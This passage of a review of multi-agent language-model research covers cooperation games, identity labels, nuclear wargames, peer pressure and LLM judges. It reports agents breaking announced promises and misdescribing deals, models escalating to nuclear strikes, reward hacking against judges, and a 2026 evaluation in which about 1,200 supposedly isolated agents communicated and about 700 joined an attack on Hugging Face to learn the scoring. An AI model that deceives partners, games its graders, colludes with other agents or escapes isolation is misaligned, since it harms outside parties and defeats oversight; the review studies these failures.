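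Once the outcome is settled, any further payments are wasted. Suppose the partners never pay and the model pays 2 units per round. After six rounds the pool holds 12 units, and even if all six players paid the maximum from then on, they would add only 96, which is too little to reach the target of 120. The table shows the average payments in each game after the target had been reached or had become impossible.

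| Model | Partners who never pay | Partners who always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three of the models almost completely stopped making payments. The two that didn't were versions without a reasoning mode, and the prompt never showed the running total, so they may have failed to track it. If so, a prompt that displays the total should stop most of their payments.

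In games with partners who paid a fixed amount, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments for every model except Grok. Risk, alone or in combination with partner type, explained at most 5%, but would explain half for a player who always chose the best reply. The models therefore respond to what others do, which makes "habit" too simple a description, but they rarely choose the best reply. They played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 scripted games, and in all 186 the best reply happened to be a fair share.

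Stronger reasoning might improve these replies without making models more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to free-ride in public goods games with sanctions, although two of the models, o1-preview and o3-mini-high, had only one run each.

### Mixed groups and imitation

Five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although six copies of Gemini never missed it. Gemini contributes exactly what the target requires, so the group falls short when Qwen skips the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok contribute more than they need to. This looked wasteful when all the agents were copies of one model, but in a mixed group it can make up for a missed contribution.

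Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from these games to simulate a population in which agents copy more successful ones. An agent compares itself with a random other and switches to that agent's model with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the other's average payoff minus its own.

If the whole population is one group of six, the model that contributes least does best. All six share the same pool, so an agent that contributes less than the others always has a higher expected payoff, unless the group misses the target and the catastrophe is certain. This favoured Qwen and made groups less likely to reach the target. At a risk of 0.9, they reached it 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random. In a population of 30, an agent also competes with agents in other groups, so making its own group fail puts it at a large disadvantage.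 Gemini then did best at moderate and high risk.

This result depends on which models are available and how strongly agents favour higher payoffs, so it doesn't predict which model would spread in practice. But it shows that behaviour rewarded in a test with one small group can be a disadvantage in a larger population.

### Hundreds of agents with written strategies

Asking a model for every move becomes expensive in large groups, so Willis and colleagues ask it once for a strategy in plain language, then have the same model turn the strategy into a short program. The programs play each other for 20 rounds. In each round, a program either cooperates or doesn't, and its only input is how many others cooperated in earlier rounds.

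Each request for a strategy includes one of eight words describing the attitude it should reflect. Four describe a collective attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and four describe the opposite, such as "selfish" and "opportunistic". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude and game, for a total of 9,216. The study therefore measures how models interpret a user's instruction and can't show how they would behave without one.

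Many of the strategies depend on what others do. In the public goods game with four players, Gemini's typical collective strategy is roughly to cooperate only if all three others did so in the previous round. Claude's and GPT's are closer to a rule of cooperating if at least one other did. This dependence explains why cooperation can collapse suddenly. In groups of Claude or GPT strategies, welfare drops sharply when the collective share falls to around 40%, presumably because too few players cooperate to keep the rest cooperating. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies cooperate more until the last round.

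The models rank differently in the other games. In the collective-risk game, Claude's groups did well when at least about 40% of their strategies were collective, compared with about 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini. This version has no risk to vary, because players receive a guaranteed benefit if at least half of them cooperate. In the common-pool game, Gemini did well in every group of four, but in a group of 64 even its collective strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare.

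Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copy another user's choice of model and attitude if that choice earns more. Welfare in the next table runs from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
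| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in all three games when groups were large. The 23% score for collective risk is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever cooperated.

Agents in larger groups also had less incentive to cooperate. In the public goods game, the pool doubles and is then split among everyone, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. It therefore loses almost twice as much by contributing in the larger group. Raising the multiplier along with the group size would show how much of the collapse comes from size itself.

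### What a label does to a group

Models may respond too little to the stakes, but they can also respond too much to things that shouldn't matter. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families in each group and varied only what the agents knew about each other. Some groups saw no model family names, some saw the true names, and some saw names shuffled so that every agent had a false one.

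In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In another, they voted members out until a set number remained. The agents shared a goal, and none gained from supporting its own family. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice.

Del Giudice and colleagues looked for factions by finding clusters of agents who followed each other's votes. They then measured how well the clusters matched the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Without labels, the match with the true families was never above 0.08. With true labels, it was between 0.24 and 0.53 in the election and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the exclusion game. With shuffled labels, the clusters matched the false labels much more closely than the true families. Arbitrary colours also produced factions, so the reputations of particular companies can't be the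 main cause.

The table compares groups that saw true labels with groups that saw none. A ratio of 1.42 means 42% more. In the third task, the group elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question from GPQA-Diamond became the group's answer.

| Task | Agents | Rounds | Text generated | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 9 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 0.96 |
| Leader election | 12 | 1.46 | 1.82 | 0.86 |
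| Leader election | 25 | 1.38 | 1.86 | 0.85 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 0.89 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 1.09 | 1.35 | 0.61 |
| Science questions | 9 | 1.31 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Science questions | 12 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.89 |

The labelled groups took longer to agree and also failed more often. Slower agreement alone isn't always bad, because groups can also agree too soon. The same pattern appeared in three tasks, with 50 runs per configuration, which is good evidence that labels can disrupt a group.

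This is weaker evidence of anything like loyalty, because agents choosing a leader when there is no right answer need some way to tell candidates apart, and a label is an easy one to use. The exclusion game gives them even more reason to use labels. A balanced group of nine has three agents from each family, and the game ends when three agents remain, so keeping one family is an obvious plan. The science questions are a better test in this respect, although the agents still had to elect a leader. Giving every agent the same label would also show whether the extra text in the prompt alone slows groups down.

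Seyedin and colleagues found no effect when they revealed model names in a public goods game. But their mixed groups already cooperated in 99–100% of cases without names, which left almost no room for improvement. The cooperation rate also wouldn't have shown whether revealing names slowed the discussion.

### Joint tasks and mixed motives

Games with two or three possible moves leave out most of what teams do. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, test groups on research proposals, building in Minecraft, database errors, coding, bargaining and the deception game Werewolf. They divide each task into $M$ milestones, and a language model records which agents contributed to each one. If agent $j$ contributed to $n_j$ milestones and there are $N$ agents, the group's score is

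$$\text{KPI} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j.$$

This formula gives lower scores when agents divide the work. If five agents complete every milestone but only one agent works on each, the score is 0.2, whereas a single agent that does everything scores 1. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as they added agents and attributed this to the difficulty of collaborating, but the formula may explain some of the fall.

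The benchmark also has a task score for the final result and a coordination score, in which a language model rates the group's communication and planning. In March 2025, GPT-4o-mini had the highest average task score of the five models tested, at 52.7, followed by Llama-3.1-70B at 48.0. All five are now old, but the relation between the two scores is still interesting:

| Model | Coding, task | Coding, coordination | Minecraft, task | Minecraft, coordination |
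|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.1 | 66.30 | 33.6 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.1 | 67.18 | 0.2 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 67.24 | 6.1 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.6 | 74.40 | 9.2 | 69.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.5 | 76.20 | 5.1 | 63.6 |

In coding, ranking the models by coordination score gives the exact reverse of ranking them by task score. In Minecraft, the model with the best coordination score built almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues call coordination a good indicator of task success because one model led on both scores in three scenarios, but their published figures show this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf. Five models are too few for any of these patterns to mean much statistically, but there is little sign that groups whose messages look well coordinated get more done.

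The Concordia contest tested agents whose interests only partly overlapped. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams whose agents talked and acted in five kinds of scene, such as haggling at a market, organising a strike, or negotiating an alliance between villages. In some runs, copies of the submitted agent filled most of the roles, and in others it was a visitor among agents with a different strategy. The visitor runs avoid the problem with copies because the agent has to deal with behaviour unlike its own.

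The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible scores in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline designed to act rationally. Every team had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so the contest compared the software around the model and provides little evidence about current models. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the practice set.

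Smith and colleagues conclude that agents struggled with persuasion in particular. But they marked four of the five kinds of scene, all except haggling, as requiring persuasion. A low score for persuasion is therefore hard to distinguish from a high score for haggling, which may be easier for other reasons.

### Does cooperative talk predict cooperative action?

In the public goods game by Seyedin and colleagues, agents could write messages before deciding what to pay. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own earnings. Agents contributed something in 59% of cases without messages and in 92% with public messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average contribution rose from 10 tokens to 20, and Grok 3 went from contributing in 4.5% of cases to 95%. Agents' payments generally matched their stated intentions. The main exception was Qwen Plus, whose payments clearly differed from its intentions in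 a third of the public messages that stated them.

Smaller effects in this study are less reliable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of cases the first time Seyedin and colleagues ran the condition without messages or a manager, and in 55.5% the second time. Talk alone raised Grok's cooperation from 16% to 95%, and groups that could talk and also had a manager reached 100%. Seyedin and colleagues credit the full increase from 16% to 100% to the threat of punishment by the manager.

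*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' plans, words and actions. In each of ten rounds, five agents each wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then moved. The share of announcements that agents broke varied widely by game, from 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2, from 0% to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10% to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. Where agents broke their word most often, their private plans had usually already described the deviation. However, the instructions required agents to state separately what they planned to do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

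An agent that breaks its announcement may still be cooperating. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. If all order the cheap dish, each gains 3, and if all order the expensive one, each gains 2, but a diner who is the only one to order the expensive dish gains 6.8. Groups of GPT-5.2 and groups of Llama both broke about 97–98% of their announcements. GPT-5.2's agents generally announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. Llama's did the reverse, so they cooperated almost perfectly.

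Honest talk doesn't guarantee cooperation either. When GPT and Claude agents played this game together, nearly all of them at first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully saying they would order the expensive dish. Their ratings of trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although they were no more cooperative. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to believe their promises, and it earned 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62.

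*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of one-round games, found that nine models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so this is weaker evidence about promises that models make themselves. Models took 73% of the opportunities to gain by deviating without hurting the group, but only 38% of the opportunities to gain at the group's expense.

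People seem to be more reliable, at least in one setting. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples of models both keeping and breaking such promises. GPT-5.5 wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust, and both players then cooperated. Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another game, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, so even a player who trusted the message would have had to check the payoffs to know what Claude was proposing.

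## When do groups of agents escalate a conflict or agree too readily?

Most tests of mediation and cooperation give higher scores for more agreement. That makes sense when the danger is a quarrel, but a group can also fail by settling on a bad answer because nobody objects. On a single score for "collaboration", that group would rank above one that argued its way to a better answer. The two failures can also happen together, when agents agree to do something drastic.

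### Similar wording and shared views

In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, debate 362 topics from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. One copy played an analyst who relied on evidence, the other played an ethicist who cared about values, and a third agent acted as a neutral moderator.

To measure agreement, Reza turned each debater's final statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists $u$ and $v$:

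$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The average score was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 in debates that lasted seven rounds. Reza concludes that agents have an innate tendency to seek consensus.

Two statements can be very similar without agreeing. "We should keep the reserve until June" and "We shouldn't keep the reserve until June" have the same subject and almost the same words, so many embedding models would give them a high similarity score. Reza's example of a debate that polarised, about whether critics judge films by ideology, ended with a score of 0.770, higher than the 0.715 after the first round of the debate that Reza presents as ideal consensus.

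Even real agreement wouldn't show that the debaters had sought it. They were copies of one model and didn't have to defend opposite sides, so they may have agreed from the start. A possible baseline is the similarity between final statements from two separate debates on the same topic. If those were about as similar as final statements from the same debate, the conversation would have contributed little to the agreement. Asking each debater privately whether it accepts the original claim would also help.

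The measure does pick up some large differences. When Reza told two copies of gpt-oss-20B, a larger open model, to be contrarian, a sizeable number of their debates ended with similarity scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Fewer ended that low when the moderator actively looked for common ground. A moderator can make agents' statements more alike, but the scores don't show whether either agent changed its mind.

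### Peer pressure

In Erisken and colleagues' study, every agent rates a moral statement from 1 to 7, which avoids the wording problem. Most groups settled on a single number within four rounds. But this is little evidence of how readily models agree by default, because the researchers chose a prompt that made most groups converge.

The agents' explanations are more informative. Each agent gave its reason in one sentence, which an LLM judge then labelled. The table shows how often models attributed their convergence to peer pressure. All of these models are small or older.

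| Group | Peer pressure given as the reason |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7% |
| Six different models | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.2% |

These differences are large, but they may partly reflect how models explain themselves. An agent that copies the majority gets the label if it writes "I agree with the group", but not if it gives a moral argument instead. Gemini's 0.2% is therefore weak evidence of independence. It would be better to measure how far an agent moves from its first answer when the other agents follow a script. This would capture change within one conversation, unlike the "preference drift" inferred from SocialBench.

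The average of the six models' solo answers didn't reliably predict what the mixed group would decide either. Testing each model separately is therefore a poor substitute for testing the group, even if the tester knows which models are in it.

Erisken and colleagues also had agents talk only to a supervisor, which summarised the other agents' answers for them. Peer pressure accounted for 28.5% of the explanations when the supervisor only sought consensus, and 43.9% when it also tried to talk agents out of their first answers. The researchers suggest that the hostile supervisor made agents rely more on one another. But most of the pressure may have come from the supervisor, because the agents heard about one another only through it, and it was instructed to change everyone's answer and still make them converge.

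### Public talk and private monologue

An agent could go along with a group in public while writing something different in private. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) gave ten agents a public channel, a private monologue that only the researcher could read, and a way to whisper to each other. Over 16 turns, a scripted facilitator moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming, threats of exclusion and loyalty tests.

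Fukui ran more than 600 simulations with four models in Japanese and English. The agents received no extra ethical instructions, a short list of rules, the same rules with reasons, or a description of themselves as thoughtful and empathetic. The main outcome was a dissociation index, meant to capture a gap between private ethical thinking and public compliance:

$$DI = z(m) + z(p) - z(s).$$

Here $m$ is the monologue ratio, $p$ measures protective language, $s$ measures sexual language, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the average for runs in the same language. Fukui's other index, for unhealthy group dynamics, swaps the last two signs:

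$$CPI = z(m) + z(s) - z(p).$$

The two indices add up to $2z(m)$, so more monologue raises both. Neither formula directly compares what an agent says in public with what it writes in private about the same event. If protective language counts wherever it appears, an agent that writes long monologues and defends others openly could get a high dissociation score even when its public and private statements agree.

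With Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese, the short list of rules raised the index and adding reasons lowered it again. Fukui calls this a full replication of an earlier result, but the Llama runs came from that earlier study, so it seems to be a reanalysis. The other three models didn't show the pattern, and none of the effects in 18 tests on them was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. All the agents, including the controls, also had a separate prompt full of alignment instructions, so the extra instructions may have had little left to change.

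GPT-4o mini repeated the wording of its ethical instructions more than the other models in nearly all conditions, but it used the fewest phrases that suggest deliberation, such as "if … then" or "from her perspective". Across 24 combinations of model, instruction and language, the correlation between repeating the instructions and using such phrases was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero. An agent that talks about dignity and respect in a group may therefore just be repeating its prompt.

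The deliberation scores are crude, though, because they count keywords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest raw counts, but it also wrote the most. Per 1,000 characters of English, Qwen3-Next-80B used 0.87 of these keywords, more than twice Claude's 0.39. The model also writes the monologue because the prompt asks for one, so it isn't reliable evidence of the agent's true opinion.

### Three ways to code escalation

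In Fukui's study, the facilitator's script raised the pressure. To find out whether agents escalate a conflict themselves, a tester first has to decide what counts as escalation. Benchmarks have used hostile language, the severity of actions, and the breakdown of talks. Three invented endings to the budget quarrel show how these can differ:

| What happens next | Hostile language | Severe action | Breakdown of talks |
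|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas insults Imke, then accepts her proposal | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth politely mentions that she has already paid the contractor all €30,000 | No | Yes | No |
| Imke thanks everyone and leaves the negotiation for good | No | No | Yes |

The flame-war study used a list of hostile terms, which would catch only insults. AgentMediation, in which competing litigants polarised, rates the risk of going to court, which is closer to measuring breakdown. Wargames score actions, and this can reveal an agent that does serious damage while sounding reasonable, though someone has to decide how serious each action is.

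### Eight nations and 27 actions

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model lead eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Another model summarised the consequences. Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level $x$ a score of $2^x - 4$:

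| Severity | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation's score for a turn is the sum of the scores for its actions. A nuclear strike therefore counts as much as 15 acts of posturing, and a nation that takes more actions can score higher even if none of them is more severe. The next table shows results from ten simulations per model in the neutral scenario, which began without an attack. Percentages are shares of all actions.

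| Model | Violent, non-nuclear | Nuclear | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |

GPT-4's escalation score is more than twice that of Llama-2-Chat, even though GPT-4 never used violence and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 scores slightly higher than GPT-4-Base, although nuclear strikes made up a far smaller share of GPT-3.5's actions.

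GPT-4-Base and GPT-3.5 had similar average scores, but the published action counts show that they behaved differently. GPT-4-Base made about 20 nuclear strikes per simulation, which contributed 57% of its score. Nuclear strikes contributed 3% of GPT-3.5's score, and at least half of its score came from posturing.

Rivera and colleagues found no statistically significant de-escalation in any model or scenario. Average escalation scores were higher at the end than at the start, although most of these increases weren't significant either. In some runs, the score jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, and they couldn't find a reliable pattern behind these jumps.

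These results are now dated, and GPT-4-Base was never typical of deployed models because it was not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. The word "neutral" is also a bit misleading because some nations had instructions to change the world order and others to preserve it, so they were in conflict before the first turn.

### Nuclear crises in 2026

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer and more detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Because each game had only two players, the results can't show how coalitions or majorities affect escalation.

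Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time, and their actions didn't have to match their announcements. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered them for the analysis but gave the models only descriptions.

In Payne's paper, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. At least one side used nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, in every game, and both sides did so in 95% of them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, which fits Payne's figure for signalling by both sides.

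| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself. Each appearance is then about seven percentage points, so the last column represents zero, one and two all-out wars. The simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more severe one to represent an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's wars resulted from such replacements, after it had chosen lesser nuclear moves. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A test of a model's tendencies should score the action it chose, because the outcome also depends on chance.

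GPT-5.2 described one of these moves, a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes, as "strictly limited to military targets". A search for hostile words would probably have missed it. Announcements also did not reliably predict severe actions. Claude's actions at the low end of the scale matched its announcements 84% of the time, but in the middle range, 70% of its actions were more severe than it had announced.

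Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. Models sometimes became less aggressive, but the mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for models to learn, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design offers a simpler explanation. Every game had a winner, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. A player who wants to win such a game has little reason to concede. Huynh and colleagues found that most models stopped contributing at zero risk when given a different goal, so it would be worth rerunning Payne's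 games with a negotiated peace as the best outcome for both sides.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one, so deadlines seem to have mattered a lot for it. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

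Payne also reports that opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions and concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. Judging that conclusion requires knowing how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions. If they did so 10% of the time, nuclear threats would look fairly effective.

Small samples are a particular problem here. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models changed their decisions when a crisis prompt was reworded or run again. The benchmark repeats its runs, randomises the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. Payne's comparison of models playing themselves has only one game per model, in different scenarios. Claude's game ended after 7 turns and GPT-5.2's lasted 40, but a single game is very weak evidence of how either model usually behaves.

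### Persisting with a failing investment

Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. Unlike conflict escalation, it doesn't require hostility. People do it when they sit through a terrible film because they paid for the ticket.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapts a classic experiment on escalation of commitment for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model plays a financial executive who gives $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, it learns how that division has done and splits another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, the model acting alone gave it an average of $4.65 million, and never more than $8 million in 500 runs, whereas people tend to give more to a failing division they chose themselves.

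Barkett and colleagues then ran the task 500 times with two agents that exchanged three rounds of messages before the decision. In every run, the first investment had gone badly.

| Relationship | Runs | Escalated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers who decide together | 251 | 249 | 99.2% |
| A vice-president who decides and an assistant who advises | 249 | 115 | 46.2% |

This gap is too large to be explained by chance, and it suggests that a second agent with an equal say didn't prevent bad decisions, at least for this model and task. Perhaps one peer proposed staying with the same division and the other politely agreed. Barkett and colleagues could test this by scripting one agent's first message to argue for the other division.

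The rates don't show how much money the agents wasted, because each run counts only as escalation or not. The counts are consistent, but a column that should give the average share for one division repeats the escalation rates and doesn't fit the overall average.

Hierarchy can't be the whole explanation either. Even the pairs with a vice-president escalated in almost half of their runs, while the model alone always put most of the money elsewhere. The discussion may have caused this difference, but the pairs also had longer conversations and different prompts. A single agent that reflects for three rounds before deciding would be a useful control.

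### Cooperation towards a harmful end

The peers in this experiment may have worked together smoothly, and a test that scored only their cooperation would have missed the problem. Cooperation can also harm people outside the agreement, as when Ruth and Tomas split the whole budget without Imke.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The group's main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

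In a public goods game, an agent earns a high cooperation score by giving up some of its own payoff to help the group. A test can distinguish helpful from harmful cooperation only if the group can hurt somebody outside it. A tester could give several agents a shared task that they can finish only by breaking a rule, and count how many refuse, object to the plan or alert a person. The tester could also vary how many of the others have already joined in, to see whether an agent that refuses when alone still refuses when outnumbered.

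## Can a language model judge a group conversation?

Most scores for free conversation come from an LLM judge. These judges are fairly good at finding something specific, such as whether two parties agreed on a price, but they seem to be much worse at deciding which of two group conversations is better.

### SOTOPIA's seven scores

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of such a judge. Two agents play characters with private goals. For example, one wants to sell a chair for $90 and the other wants to buy it for $80. After at most 20 turns, GPT-4 reads the conversation and scores each agent on seven dimensions, giving a whole number and a written reason for each. This is rubric scoring, in which the prompt describes each dimension and its scale, and the judge rates one conversation at a time.

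To validate the scores, Zhou and colleagues gave crowdworkers the same questions about 200 conversations and averaged their ratings. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and these averages.

| Dimension | Range | Models playing | People playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
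| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | – |

GPT-4's ratings matched the crowdworkers' best on goal completion, the dimension with the most definite answer. In four of the other five dimensions that allow a comparison, they matched less well for human players than for AI players. The paper says that the correlation fell on everything except goal completion, but its table also shows a rise for social rules. When GPT-4 disagreed with the crowdworkers, it was more often too generous than too harsh.

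A second experiment suggests that GPT-4 could judge goal completion without being misled by style. On the 20 hardest tasks, people wrote an average of 16.8 words per turn, while GPT-4's agents wrote 45.5 and always rephrased the other side's remark before answering. As a judge, GPT-4 still gave people higher scores for goal completion (about 6 out of 10, compared with 4.85 for its own agents), but it gave both about 9.2 for believability.

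### Training an agent on a judge's scores

A judge that scores every agent too high by the same amount does little harm, because the difference between two agents' scores stays the same. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the judge overrated some agents more than others. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, first to imitate conversations between GPT-4 agents and then to learn from its own conversations. In both stages, they kept the conversations that GPT-4 rated highly for goal completion. The next table shows the results on the hardest tasks.

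| Agent | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the small model almost as highly as itself, but people still rated it about a point below GPT-4. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's also grew as training went on.

The way the training conversations were selected is a more likely cause than GPT-4 rating its own style more highly. The small model learned from conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly, including some that it had rated too highly, so the small model also learned from the judge's mistakes. The small model may have learned to write like GPT-4 as well, but GPT-4's own agents write in that style too, and the judge overrated them by less than half as much.

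The training did work to some extent. Human raters scored the trained model about two points higher than the untrained one on both believability and relationship. The judge's scores overstated the improvement.

Newer judges still have this problem. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives examples of dialogue models that were trained on a judge's ratings and raised their scores without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking. Ratings from the strongest judge in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. With 50 samples, the true correlations could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6, and even 0.6 is a weak basis for training.

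### Pairwise choices and Cohen's kappa

A judge can read two conversations and pick the better one, or sometimes call a tie, instead of scoring each conversation separately. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which pairwise choices matched human raters better than single scores did. A pairwise judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means, but it may favour whichever conversation comes first, so testers often run each comparison twice, with the order swapped.

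To validate a pairwise judge, testers have people make the same choices and count how often the judge agrees. The raw percentage can be misleading because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. If the judge and the human rater each pick the first conversation half the time, then $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Agreement of 56% then gives

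$$\kappa = \frac{0.56 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.12,$$

so the judge is only 12% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

The correction matters more when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the question is whether the parties stayed polite, and each rater says yes for 90% of conversations. They would agree on 82% of conversations by chance, so an agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. If each rater said yes half the time, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

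A judge's kappa should also be compared with how well people agree with each other. A perfect judge, one that always picked the option most people prefer, would match a randomly chosen person at least as often as two randomly chosen people match each other. A judge that matches people less often than they match each other is therefore making mistakes of its own. One that matches them more often isn't necessarily superhuman, because it may just be less erratic than a single person.

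### Recent judges on group dialogue

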